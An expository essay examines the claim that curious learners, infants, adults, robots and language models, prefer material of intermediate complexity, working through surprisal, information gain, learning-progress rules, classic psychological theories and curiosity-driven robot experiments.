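# Curiosity and intermediate complexity: do learners, human and artificial, learn best from what is neither too simple nor too unpredictable?

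## What the claim says, and how complexity and learning are measured

Curiosity is a drive for information, which people and other animals show even when the information earns them nothing. Many psychologists have argued that this drive is strongest for material of intermediate complexity. On this view, a learner loses interest in what it already knows, gives up on what it cannot make sense of, and stays longest with something in between. Interest plotted against complexity then forms an inverted U, rising to a single peak and falling. Infant researchers call their version the Goldilocks effect, in which infants are least likely to look away from moderately surprising events.

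Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, call theories "processing-based" if interest in a stimulus depends on how far the learner has already encoded it in memory, and peaks when the encoding is partial. Rival theories explain interest by the learner's own progress or by the value of the information. If they are right, the preference for intermediate complexity is a by-product, and it should appear under some conditions and vanish under others. Teachers choosing exercises and engineers choosing data for language models would both like to know whether to aim for intermediate complexity.

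### Three claims under one name

"Learners prefer the middle" can mean that learners look longest at events of intermediate complexity, that people are most curious about what they half know, or that people (or machines) learn fastest from material of intermediate difficulty. These are separate claims about attention, feeling, and learning. Writers on the subject readily switch between them, but evidence for one supports the others less than it seems to.

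In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) recorded when infants looked away from a display. They did not test what the infants had learned, and they wrote that the effect on learning still needed investigation. In a trivia study that Kidd and Hayden describe, adults reported being most curious about a question when they had some idea of the answer but lacked confidence in it. The same study found that curiosity improved learning, but it leaves open whether people learn half-known answers fastest.

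Interest, choice and learning do not always go together. A gambler can watch a roulette wheel with interest all evening and learn nothing about the next spin, while a pupil may learn a lot from a drill that bores her. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, measured choice and learning separately. Their 382 participants spent 250 trials on whichever of four guessing games they liked, and the experimenters recorded which games they chose and how well they performed by the end.

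The horizontal axis is as much of a problem as the vertical one, because experimenters have used different quantities to stand for a learner's knowledge. *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025), a review of theories of the inverted U, lists confidence, competence, complexity, surprise and exposure time among them. Two studies can therefore both report a peak "in the middle" but on different scales. Being 50 per cent confident of an answer, for example, is different from seeing an event that had a 50 per cent chance of happening.

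### Complexity depends on who is looking

Kidd and Hayden define complexity relative to the learner's current mental representations, not as a fixed property of an object. A page of algebra is too hard for a child, absorbing for a student and dull for the student's teacher. The right level therefore differs between learners and changes with a learner's experience, as de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*. An experimenter testing the claim needs a way to track that change.

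The usual measure of complexity is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigned to an event. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and an event that is certain has 0 bits.

Kidd and colleagues computed surprisal from a simple model that counts past events and updates after each new one. Suppose a screen lifts repeatedly to reveal either a toy or an empty space, and the model initially assigns the two equal probability. The toy's first appearance has a surprisal of 1 bit. After ten appearances in a row, the model assigns an eleventh a probability of 11/12, so the same toy now has a surprisal of 0.13 bits. An empty space at that point would have a surprisal of 3.6 bits.

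Surprisal describes a single event, while entropy is the average surprisal the learner should expect before the event, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin known to land heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because it usually lands on the side the learner expects.

Some of that entropy may be irreducible uncertainty, the unpredictability that remains however much is learned. A fair coin is the standard example. Participants in the 2021 experiment guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. In one of the four games, the computer picked the answer at random each time, so practice could not help. What counts as irreducible depends on what the learner can observe. Someone who could measure the motion of the thumb might predict a coin toss quite well. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric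 and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list insufficient data to explain the outcome as one source of irreducible uncertainty.

### What an observation can teach

Surprisal alone doesn't show whether there was anything to learn. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 of the measures of surprise that neuroscientists have proposed. Its first example is a person who expects a warm morning but opens the curtains and sees fresh snow. The person may be surprised because the prediction was wrong, or because the snow is a reason to trust the forecast less from now on. Surprisal measures only the failed prediction, while information gain measures the change in the person's beliefs.

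de Boer and colleagues give a small case. A shape can reappear in any of four places, and the viewer gives each a probability of 25 per cent. It reappears in the top left corner, and the viewer's probability for that corner goes up to, say, 40 per cent, while the others drop to 20. The event had a surprisal of 2 bits. The shift in the viewer's predictions comes to about 0.08 bits.

A learner deciding where to look cannot know the gain in advance, because it depends on what turns up. It can only work out the average over the possible outcomes, the expected information gain. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, set out the mathematics for scientists who want to choose the most informative experiment. For an unknown quantity θ and an outcome y, the expected gain is the entropy of y minus the entropy that y would still have, on average, if the learner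 knew θ:

expected information gain = H(y) − H(y | θ)

The entropy of the next event is the sum of the uncertainty that the learner expects to remain whatever it finds out and the uncertainty that comes from not knowing θ.

A coin of unknown bias shows the split in numbers. Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its prediction for the first toss is 50–50, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the learner knew the true bias, its remaining uncertainty would be a full bit for a fair coin and almost zero for one that nearly always landed heads. Averaged over all possible biases, this remaining uncertainty is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits. The other 0.28 bits are what the learner can expect to find out about the bias from the first toss.

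Now suppose it has seen nine heads and nine tails. The prediction for the next toss is still 50–50, and whichever side comes up will have a surprisal of exactly 1 bit. But the learner is by now fairly sure that the coin is close to fair, and one more toss will hardly move that belief. A formula in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) covers beliefs of this kind. After n heads and n tails it reduces to

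expected information gain = [ln 2 − (1/(n+2) + 1/(n+3) + … + 1/(2n+2))] / ln 2 bits

With n = 0 this gives the 0.28 bits of the first toss. With n = 9 it gives 0.035 bits, an eighth as much, and with n = 99 it gives less than 0.004. The table adds two other cases.

| What the learner knows | Entropy of the next toss | Expected information gain about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| The coin has either two heads or two tails; no tosses yet | 1 bit | 1 bit |
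| Nothing about the bias; no tosses yet | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Uniform prior, then nine heads and nine tails | 1 bit | 0.035 bits |
| Uniform prior, then eighteen heads | 0.29 bits | 0.030 bits |

A learner guided only by surprisal could not tell the first three situations apart, although there is nearly thirty times as much to learn from the trick coin as from the well-studied one. It would also much prefer the third situation to the fourth, although both offer about equally little to learn. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) criticizes surprisal because it "conflates probability with knowledge gain".

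Surprisal and the change in a learner's beliefs often rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to distinguish in experiments. After nine heads and no tails, a tenth head has a surprisal of 0.14 bits and changes the learner's beliefs about the coin's bias by less than 0.01 bits. A tail has a surprisal of 3.5 bits and changes them by 0.55 bits. An infant who stared at the tail might be responding to either quantity, and only a display that separates the two, as the balanced coin does, could show which.

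Rainforth and colleagues define the gain from a single observation as the fall in the learner's entropy about θ, whereas de Boer and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new beliefs lie from the old ones. The two definitions agree when averaged over outcomes, but for a single outcome they can differ even in sign. The tail after nine heads leaves the learner less sure of the bias, so its entropy rises and the gain is negative under the first definition, while the divergence is the 0.55 bits just given.

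The other complication is an objection from Wimmer and colleagues, who report the same split of 0.72 and 0.28 for the uniform prior. They argue that a learner with no idea of the bias should count as maximally ignorant, yet the formula attributes most of its uncertainty to chance. This is a fair objection to using expected information gain to measure how much a learner does not know, but it matters less here, where the question is how much the learner can learn from the next observation.

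### Learning curves and learning progress

Information gain is easy to apply to a coin, because we can write down the learner's beliefs. For a child learning to read, researchers usually have only a record of performance. A learning curve plots competence on a task against the time or data used to learn it, and learning progress is the slope of that curve. If a pupil gets 50 per cent of exercises right at the start, 70 per cent after twenty exercises and 72 per cent after forty, her progress was 1 percentage point per exercise over the first twenty and 0.1 points per exercise over the next twenty.

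Researchers measure learning in different ways. The 2021 experiment used the percentage of correct guesses. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* uses the reduction in prediction error, and *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* uses the rate at which a person's predictive model of the world improves. Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of change should matter. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that it should not, so that a drop in performance counts as much as an equal rise.

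A learner's rate of improvement is also harder to estimate than their current performance. Over twenty exercises, a pupil whose true success rate is 50 per cent will often score ten percentage points above or below it by luck, which is enough to hide a real gain of five points. A longer record reduces the effect of luck but takes more time and data. Ten and colleagues discuss this trade-off in their 2025 review.

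The shape of the learning curve determines whether progress is fastest in the middle, and the same review covers two common shapes. On an exponential curve, competence after time t is c = 1 − e^(−αt), where α sets the speed of learning. The slope is α(1 − c), which is largest at the start, when the learner knows nothing. On an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the slope is αc(1 − c), which peaks at 0.25α when competence is 50 per cent and is only 0.09α when it is 10 or 90 per cent. So the claim about learning holds for tasks where progress starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, but not for tasks where the first lesson brings the largest gain.

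A middling score doesn't guarantee progress either. Someone guessing at the random monster game will be right about half the time on the first day and about half the time a year later, so their learning curve is flat.

### How a language model learns, and who picks the material

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the first stage of training, the model is given an enormous quantity of text, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to lower the surprisal of the token that actually came next. Training therefore directly reduces surprisal, which psychologists have to estimate for an infant. The coin problem also applies to language models. Each digit of a random serial number has a surprisal of about 3.3 bits for a model that has never seen that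 number, however much text it has been trained on.

Many models then go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, often writing pages of intermediate steps, a checker marks the final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* that the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on whether the steps leading to it were valid.

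Unlike an infant, who can look away, a language model in the first stage of training can't choose what it sees. Its developers collect and filter the text and decide its proportions and order. Any rule that determines which material a learner meets, and when, is a curriculum. Here people set the curriculum, sometimes with the help of other programs. In the reinforcement stage, the developers normally supply the problems and the checker, but the model writes the attempts it learns from, so its current ability partly determines its training data. In some experimental systems, the model also chooses or writes the problems.

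## The view that learners seek partly known material

The processing-based theories grew out of a contradiction in the evidence on novelty. Pavlov's dogs turned towards unfamiliar stimuli, rats with nothing else to do explored the parts of a maze they didn't know, and infants look less and less at a picture they are shown repeatedly. According to Kidd and Hayden, many early researchers concluded that novelty mattered most to infants. But infants also prefer their native language to a foreign one and a familiar face to a strange one, which they wouldn't do if attention simply rose with novelty.

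Sheldon (1969) described the same puzzle in animals, which approached new things in many laboratory studies but avoided them in many field studies. Several theorists tried to reconcile these findings by proposing that each animal has an optimum level of stimulation, so that it approaches mildly new things and retreats from very new ones. They disagreed about which property should be at an optimum level, and Sheldon lists novelty, incongruity, complexity and the rate of information among the proposals.

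An optimum of this kind mostly restates the observations. Processing-based theories explain it by proposing that looking at a thing builds a memory of it, and that interest lasts as long as the memory is growing. Suppose a baby sees a mobile of wooden fish. At first glance she stores very little, perhaps a colour and some movement. She can relate what she sees next to that memory, so for a while the mobile interests her more than a new toy would. Once she has stored all she can, another look adds nothing, and she prefers the new toy. She would lose interest in a page of print early, because she knows nothing that she could relate it to. The same process can therefore produce a preference for the familiar at one moment and for the new at another.

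Infants' preference for familiar faces is weaker evidence than it seems that learners seek partly known material. A newborn may still be encoding her mother's face, but a ten-month-old has seen it for hundreds of hours. If the older infant still prefers it, comfort is a better explanation than unfinished encoding. Preferences for mobiles and other objects that meant nothing to the infant beforehand are stronger evidence.

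### Complexity, conflict and discrepancy

In 1957 the psychologists William Dember and Robert Earl proposed that each learner has a preferred level of complexity and seeks out stimuli that match it. A slightly more complex stimulus, which they called a pacer, still holds the learner's attention. By attending to it, she builds mental representations that make it less complex for her. Her preferred level then rises, and something harder becomes the next pacer. For example, a child who is happy with a four-piece jigsaw will in time leave it for one with twelve pieces. So when a learner's preference between two stimuli changes, it should shift towards the more complex one.

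Daniel Berlyne, a central figure in twentieth-century research on curiosity, argued that curiosity can arise when a stimulus sets off several incompatible responses. A half-seen figure at the end of a corridor may look like either of two colleagues, or a question may bring two answers to mind. The person then seeks information to resolve the conflict. Berlyne at first connected this with arousal. In this account, high arousal is unpleasant, and conflict drives an organism towards a more comfortable level of stimulation. He later relied less on arousal and treated curiosity as a direct response to conflict.

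Ten and colleagues restate the idea as a product:

curiosity ∝ Ē(R) × H(R)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", R is the set of responses that the stimulus has set off, Ē(R) is their average strength, and H(R) is the entropy of their relative strengths, which is highest when all are equally strong. As a person learns more about a subject, the average strength rises and the entropy falls. Someone who knows little has many weak responses, so the entropy is high but the average strength is close to zero. An expert has one strong response, so the entropy is zero. The product is small in both cases and larger for a person with a few strong, competing responses.

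Infants cannot report competing answers, so researchers instead studied how closely a stimulus resembled what infants already knew. Kinney and Kagan proposed in 1976 that infants attend most to stimuli that differ moderately from their existing mental representations. On this view, an exact repetition leaves infants nothing new to encode, and they cannot relate a stimulus to a representation if the two share nothing. In Kinney and Kagan's experiment, infants looked most often in response to sounds that the researchers estimated to be moderately different from familiar ones.

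Hunter and Ames (1988) applied the same idea to the course of a single session. An infant who has just seen an object for the first time is still encoding it and prefers it to a new one. With more exposure, she finishes encoding it and prefers the new one. Older infants encode faster, and complicated objects take longer. After thirty seconds with the same object, a ten-month-old may already prefer a new one while a four-month-old still prefers the familiar one. Two laboratories could therefore run similar experiments and correctly report opposite preferences.

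### What makes older learners want an answer

In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) criticized earlier accounts for not identifying the situations that make people curious, and for not explaining why curiosity is so intense, why it passes so quickly and why the answer so often disappoints. He interpreted curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that comes from noticing a gap in one's knowledge.

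The gap is between what a person knows and what she wants to know. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009) explain in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* that the theory assumes a little knowledge sharply increases how much a person wants to know. Someone who has never thought about the temperatures of the planets has no wish to know which is hottest. If she learns that it isn't the one closest to the Sun, she wants the answer. Early learning therefore widens the gap. Later, her knowledge catches up with what she wants to know, and her curiosity fades.

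*The Psychology of Curiosity*, Smus's summary of Loewenstein's paper, attributes part of this to a shift of focus. People who know little about a subject think about what they do know, but at some point, as they learn more, they begin to think about what is missing. How large the gap feels depends on both the number of missing items and their share of the whole. A person who can name four of the five American states on the Pacific feels a larger gap than one who can name 49 of the 50 states, although each is missing one name.

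Smus also describes an experiment in which people could uncover the cells of a grid. They uncovered more cells when each one showed part of a single animal than when each one hid a different animal. The amount of picture behind a cell was the same in both versions, but with the single animal, the next cell might reveal what the animal was. The theory predicts more curiosity when one more piece could close the entire gap.

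In later work with Russell Golman, Loewenstein built the theory around questions. *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom* compares a question to a goal or reference point. People want answers to the questions that others put to them or that they put to themselves, and the theory does not assume that they want answers to any others. Ten and colleagues express the core of it as

curiosity ∝ w × H(π)

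Here π is the set of probabilities a person gives to the possible answers, and w is the attention she pays to the question. Attention grows with importance and surprise, both of which can increase as she learns. The formula is Ten and colleagues' reading of Golman and Loewenstein's theory, and Golman and Loewenstein did not write curiosity this way. It leaves out a part of the theory in which people care whether a belief is pleasant to hold, which could explain why someone puts off opening a letter from the hospital.

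The product of a rising factor and a falling one does not always peak in the middle. Let k stand for knowledge, from 0 to 1, and let uncertainty be 1 − k. If attention, w, equals k, the product is k(1 − k), which is zero at both ends and highest at k = 1/2. But if a person who knows nothing already gives a quarter of her full attention, so that w = 1/4 + (3/4)k, the peak moves down to k = 1/3. If she starts at half of full attention, the peak is at k = 0, and her curiosity only falls as she learns. A patient waiting for a diagnosis may be in this position, because she thinks constantly about a result she knows nothing about. The inverted U therefore depends on people giving little attention to subjects they know nothing about, which is a safer assumption for planets than for diagnoses. The same condition applies to the strength of responses in Berlyne's formula.

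Janet Metcalfe and her colleagues proposed a mechanism that does without uncertainty. In their theory of the region of proximal learning, a person who reads a question also senses how close she is to retrieving the answer. The closer it feels, the more curious she is, until the answer comes. Metcalfe's group did not put this into mathematical notation, but Ten and colleagues do:

curiosity ∝ (1 − AR) × g(F)

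F is the feeling of knowing the answer, and AR is 1 if the person has retrieved it and 0 if she hasn't. The function g is convex, so equal increases in F add more when F is already high. If g(F) is F², for example, a rise in F from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.12, while a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.32. As knowledge grows, curiosity rises more and more steeply, then drops to zero when the person retrieves the answer. This is only loosely an inverted U, because curiosity peaks on the verge of knowing and not halfway there. According to the theory, such a preference may be useful because people retain new information better when it connects with something familiar.

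John Atkinson's theory of achievement motivation, also from 1957, was about choosing goals. A person estimates her chance of success, P. Success at a hard task is worth more to her than success at an easy one, so Atkinson set its value at 1 − P. Multiplying the value by the chance of getting it gives

motivation ∝ P × (1 − P)

The product peaks when P is 50 per cent, just as the slope of an S-shaped learning curve peaks at 50 per cent competence. On this account, a child throwing rings at a peg would stand at a middle distance from it. In Atkinson's full model, the curve can also turn upside down. A child who fears failure more than she wants success should most avoid an even chance, and stand either so close that she cannot miss or so far away that nobody would expect her to score.

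Ten and colleagues extend the theory to curiosity because people learn by trying things and seeing what happens. Expectancy can also guide choices that the other mechanisms can't easily handle. For example, an adult deciding whether to take up the piano has no competing answers to weigh, but she can estimate whether she would ever play well.

These mechanisms are attractive partly because they require little computation. Conflict, the feeling that an answer is close, and a guess about one's chances are all available at the moment of choice, so the learner doesn't need to track her past performance. Ten and colleagues argue that following these signals would lead her roughly to the material on which she would improve most. They also cite work showing that people report boredom more often when a task demands too much or too little of their mental resources. This fits a mechanism that keeps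 people from wasting limited attention on either kind of task.

### One question, four states of knowledge

Ten and colleagues illustrate conflict with the question of which planet in the solar system is hottest. The answer is Venus, whose thick atmosphere traps heat, although Mercury is closer to the Sun. The table shows invented values for the response strength, attention weight and feeling of familiarity of four people who hear the question, on a scale from 0 to 1, with g(F) = F². Only the order of the values within a column is meaningful.

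| State of knowledge | Conflict (strength × entropy) | Information gap (attention × entropy) | Familiarity (F² until retrieval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idea; all eight planets equally likely | 0.05 × 3 bits = 0.15 | 0.1 × 3 bits = 0.30 | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Torn between Venus and Mercury | 0.6 × 1 bit = 0.60 | 0.8 × 1 bit = 0.80 | 0.7² = 0.49 |
| Name on the tip of the tongue | 0.9 × 0 bits = 0 | Depends on the question | 0.9² = 0.81 |
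| Knows that it is Venus | 0.95 × 0 bits = 0 | 0.9 × 0 bits = 0 | 0 (answer retrieved) |

The formulas give the same order of curiosity for three of these people. The one who is torn should be the most curious, then the one with no idea, then the one who knows. An experiment that compared only these three could not tell the theories apart.

Berlyne's and Metcalfe's accounts differ on what happens when someone has a name on the tip of her tongue. She can picture the planet, knows that it is second from the Sun and remembers that it shares its name with a goddess, but she can't recall the name. Ten and colleagues point out that there is no conflict here, because everything she has in mind is consistent, so Berlyne's formula gives zero. Yet people in this state feel a particularly strong urge to find the answer, which Metcalfe's group took as evidence that curiosity rises steeply just before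 retrieval. Conflict therefore can't be necessary for curiosity, though it may be sufficient.

Her information gap could be small or large, depending on the question. She has no uncertainty left about which planet is hottest, but plenty about what that planet is called. Loewenstein evidently meant the theory to cover such cases, because Smus's summary lists things people once knew and have forgotten among those that make them curious. But the formula yields a prediction only after someone has decided which question the person is asking herself.

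A fifth person might say "Mercury" at once and feel sure of it. She has one strong response, no sense of uncertainty and an answer that satisfies her, so all three formulas give zero. Yet the correct answer would change her beliefs more than those of the person who hesitated. On these theories, curiosity depends on what people think they know, so it does not lead them to check answers they are wrongly sure of.

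Researchers also disagree about what counts as uncertainty. Ten and colleagues use entropy for the information gap, but Kang and colleagues, whose team included Loewenstein, used P(1 − P), where P is a person's confidence that her own guess is right. This is the same expression as Atkinson's, and it ranks people differently from entropy. The person with no idea has an entropy of 3 bits, the most that eight planets allow, but her confidence in a guess is only 1/8, so P(1 − P) is 0.11. The person torn between two planets has only 1 bit of entropy, but her confidence of 1/2 gives P(1 − P) its maximum value, 0.25. P(1 − P) therefore produces the inverted U without any role for attention.

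P(1 − P), where P is a person's confidence in her answer, can be highest even when she has no partial knowledge. For example, a person who knows nothing about planets and is asked "Is Venus hotter than Mercury?" has a confidence of 1/2 in whichever answer she picks, so P(1 − P) is at its maximum. A study that relies on this measure should therefore use questions that people can't get right half the time by guessing.

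### Was the middle measured or assumed?

The standing objection to the processing-based theories is that they were circular. For decades nobody had an independent measure of how complex a stimulus was for a particular infant, so a theorist could say that whichever pattern infants looked at longest was moderately complex for them. Hunter and Ames's theory was especially open to this objection. A preference for the familiar object could mean that the infants were still encoding it, a preference for the new one that they had finished, and no preference that they were somewhere in between. Because researchers could not predict how long encoding should take, the theory could account for any result.

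Dember and Earl's theory was less open to that criticism than the others. It predicts that preferences shift only towards greater complexity. To test this, an experimenter has to rank two stimuli by complexity, for instance by the number of elements they contain, but doesn't have to know which level the learner prefers. A shift towards the simpler stimulus would count against the theory. This tests how preferences change, but it doesn't show whether interest peaks at intermediate complexity at any one time.

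Ideal-learner models offer a more general way to test this view. The counting model that Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin used to study the Goldilocks effect calculates each event's surprisal from the sequence of events, without using data on where the infants looked. If the infants had attended most to the rarest or the most common events, the result would have counted against the view. Kidd and Hayden count the U-shaped curve of looks away as support for the older accounts, and it is better support than those accounts had before because the experiment could have contradicted them.

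The theories, however, concern how far an infant has encoded something, while the experiments measure the model's surprisal, which depends only on what has happened so far and how often. The model is an ideal learner that registers each event completely and never forgets, so it has no partly encoded memories. An infant could have finished encoding a toy and still be moderately surprised to see it appear, or could expect the toy with near certainty while still working out its shape. Even so, partial encoding and moderate surprisal may well go together in most displays.

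The infant theories also don't specify how many bits are too many. A peak in attention at 2 bits or at 5 would count as intermediate, as long as attention fell on either side. The theories for older learners make more specific predictions. P(1 − P) predicts that curiosity peaks at exactly 50 per cent confidence, while the region of proximal learning predicts a peak just short of knowing. Adults can rate their confidence and curiosity separately, so an experimenter can check where the peak falls.

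## The view that learners follow their own progress

Suppose two pupils each get 60 per cent of their algebra exercises right. One was at 40 per cent a week ago, and the other has been at 60 per cent for months. Atkinson's formula, P × (1 − P), gives both a motivation of 0.24. According to the learning progress hypothesis, the first pupil should be more interested, because improvement attracts learners.

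The idea came from research on artificial learners. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a version of it in 1991, and the roboticists Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer later suggested that human brains work this way too. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) gives the example of an infant who can watch her own hand, a wall or the passing cars. She already knows that the wall will stay put, and she can never predict the colour of the next car. But she can get better at predicting where her hand will go, so she should watch her hand. Although she never measures complexity, an observer would say that she likes intermediate complexity.

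Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes object to theories in which learners seek intermediate complexity for its own sake. They argue that "intermediate" means nothing until someone picks a scale and its end points, which is a fairly arbitrary choice, and that something moderately complex may contain nothing the learner can use. Their own hypothesis adds a feedback loop, in which curiosity helps people learn and learning makes them more curious. A pupil who begins to improve should therefore become more interested, and one who stops improving should lose interest even if her score has not dropped.

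Matthews, Stupacher and Vuust (2023), in *The Pleasurable Urge to Move to Music*, apply the hypothesis to rhythm. Listeners most want to move to moderately syncopated rhythms, and the usual explanation is a balance between predictability and surprise. Matthews and his co-authors propose instead that listeners enjoy the errors they can learn to correct. Scat singing in the middle of a jazz standard is surprising, but a listener can fit it into what she knows of jazz. In a heavy metal song, it would probably annoy her. The inverted U for rhythm fits the older explanation equally well.

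### From rewarding errors to rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber worked on programs with two parts, a world model that predicts what will happen next and a controller that chooses actions. Many researchers trained the world model on random actions, which wasted time on things it could already predict. Schmidhuber first tried rewarding the controller whenever the model made a mistake. As the model learned, it would make fewer mistakes, so the controller would earn less reward and switch to other actions. This works as long as the model can learn to correct every mistake. If one available action is rolling a die, the controller can keep earning rewards from it for ever, because the model can't learn to predict the result.

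Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, therefore rewarded expected improvement instead. He added a module that learns how far to trust the world model's prediction in each situation. After each experience, the program updates this module and rewards the controller according to the change in the module's estimate. Schmidhuber tested the program in an artificial world of 100 states, which reacted to the program's actions partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

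He later generalized the idea in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), where the learner tries to find ever shorter descriptions of everything it has observed. It makes progress when a description gets shorter. For example, someone who has filled a page with 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes progress when she sees the pattern and can replace the page with "keep doubling". She can make no progress on a page of random digits, which can't be shortened, and little more on a page she has already reduced to a rule.

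### The progress rule, step by step

Most versions of the rule follow the same procedure:

1. The learner tries an activity and adds its error to a list kept for that activity.
2. It averages the recent errors on the list and compares them with the average of earlier ones.
3. It chooses the activity whose average error has fallen most.
4. Every so often it chooses at random, which keeps the other lists up to date.

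Consider a learner with three guessing games. It has mastered one, the second is random, and it is improving at the third.

| Game | Earlier success | Recent success | Distance from 50 per cent now | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 98% | 98% | 48 points | 0 points |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Learnable | 55% | 70% | 20 points | 15 points |

A learner that prefers success near 50 per cent chooses the random game and never leaves it. A learner that seeks errors also chooses that game, because it is wrong there half the time. A learner that follows its own progress chooses the learnable game. Once its success there levels off, it stops making progress and has no more reason to play that game than the other two.

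Researchers call the trap in the random game the noisy television problem. A television that changes channel at random is always surprising, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors will keep watching it. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. The error can be both large and permanent. In the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half of the 900 cells show a new random pattern of 200 black or white pixels on each visit. The best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the agent trains.

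*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a test of the problem in a maze. The experimenters added a television that changed channel at random when the agent took a certain action. Agents rewarded for prediction error then learned far more slowly to reach the goal, though some reached it consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

An alternative to following progress, proposed in the 2017 paper on the moving leaves, is to have the agent predict only features that its actions can influence or that can affect it. This rules out the leaves. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this fails if the agent can change the channel on a noisy TV, because the channel then depends on the agent's actions but what appears on it is still random.

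Ten and colleagues observe that a preference for middling competence can also attract learners to random games. The risk depends on the number of possible outcomes. A learner guessing random digits is right only 10 per cent of the time, so a learner seeking 50 per cent accuracy would avoid them. A learner that follows its own progress avoids all random games, because its score never improves.

### Robots that followed their progress

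The list of three games was given in advance. A robot that can set each of its motors to any speed has no such list, so it has to work out what counts as one activity. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a program that starts by treating everything the robot can do as a single activity. When enough examples have built up, the program divides them into two parts so that the outcomes within each part are as similar as possible. It keeps a separate list of errors for each part and can divide any part again later.

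Separate lists matter because some activities are harder to predict than others. Suppose a robot's average error is 0.8 when it grips objects and 0.2 when it follows a light. If it compared its latest errors with those just before, regardless of activity, switching from gripping to following the light would look like progress of 0.6. The robot would be rewarded for changing activity even if it had learned nothing.

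The first test used a simulated two-wheeled robot that shared a room with a toy and tried to predict how far away the toy would be. The robot could also make sounds, and their pitch determined what the toy did, but the robot was not told any of the following rules. At some pitches the toy moved at random. At others it jumped to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. At the remaining pitches the toy stood still, and the distance depended on how the robot set its wheels, which was harder to learn but possible.

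For about 250 steps, the robot made all kinds of sounds. Then it concentrated on the pitches that made the toy jump to it, and once it could predict these well, it moved on to the pitches that made the toy stand still. It made few of the sounds that set the toy moving at random. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the harder of the two predictable parts about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random, and ended with a slightly lower error.

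The random robot was ahead at first because a third of its actions fell in the harder part, which the researchers were scoring, while the progress-following robot was working on the easy sounds. After about 3,000 actions, the progress-following robot turned to the harder part and spent 85 per cent of its time there. The researchers also tried a robot that sought the largest errors, and it spent its time on uninformative sounds.

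For the second experiment, they put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. It could turn its head, bite and swing a leg, and it tried to predict whether it would see an object, have something in its mouth or detect something swinging in front of it. It received no reward for biting or hitting anything.

In one run, the robot began at random and then spent a while only moving its head. Next it bit in every direction, usually at nothing, and then swung its leg just as aimlessly. Later it turned towards the toy it could bite and bit it often, and finally it learned to hit the other toy. Since each run took hours, Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, used them to build a simulation, and ran it 200 times. In 34 per cent of runs, the simulated robot followed the full sequence, moving its head first, and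 biting and hitting aimlessly before it did either successfully. It reached a period of regular successful biting in every run, and of successful hitting in 78 per cent.

These experiments show that a learner can move from easy to harder activities without a teacher or any measure of difficulty. They are weaker evidence against a preference for intermediate complexity, because neither Schmidhuber nor Oudeyer's group tested a learner that aimed for intermediate error. Schmidhuber compared his learner only with random exploration, and Oudeyer's group reported only play-mat runs that used the progress rule. Oudeyer's group also said that their system was not a model of human development.

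### A network that chose what to learn from

Twomey and Westermann (2017), in *Curiosity-based learning in infants*, did set out to model infants, but their learner keeps no record of past errors. It is an autoencoder, a neural network that receives a description of a picture and learns to reproduce that description. The pictures were eight drawings of made-up animals, each described by four numbers giving neck length, leg length, tail width and the distance between the ears. Psychologists had earlier shown the same drawings to ten-month-olds. The network's error in reproducing a description stands for how long an infant would look at the picture.

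When the network sees a drawing, the standard training rule changes its connections in proportion to

(i − o) × o × (1 − o)

where i is a feature of the drawing and o is the network's attempt to reproduce it, both between 0 and 1. The first factor is the mismatch. The other two together measure how readily the network can change, which is greatest when o is 0.5. If i is 1 and o is already 0.95, the product is only 0.002. If o is 0.05, the mismatch is very large but the product is still just 0.045. It peaks at 0.148, when o is 1/3. The network therefore changes most when the mismatch is fairly large but not extreme, and this inverted U comes straight from the training rule.

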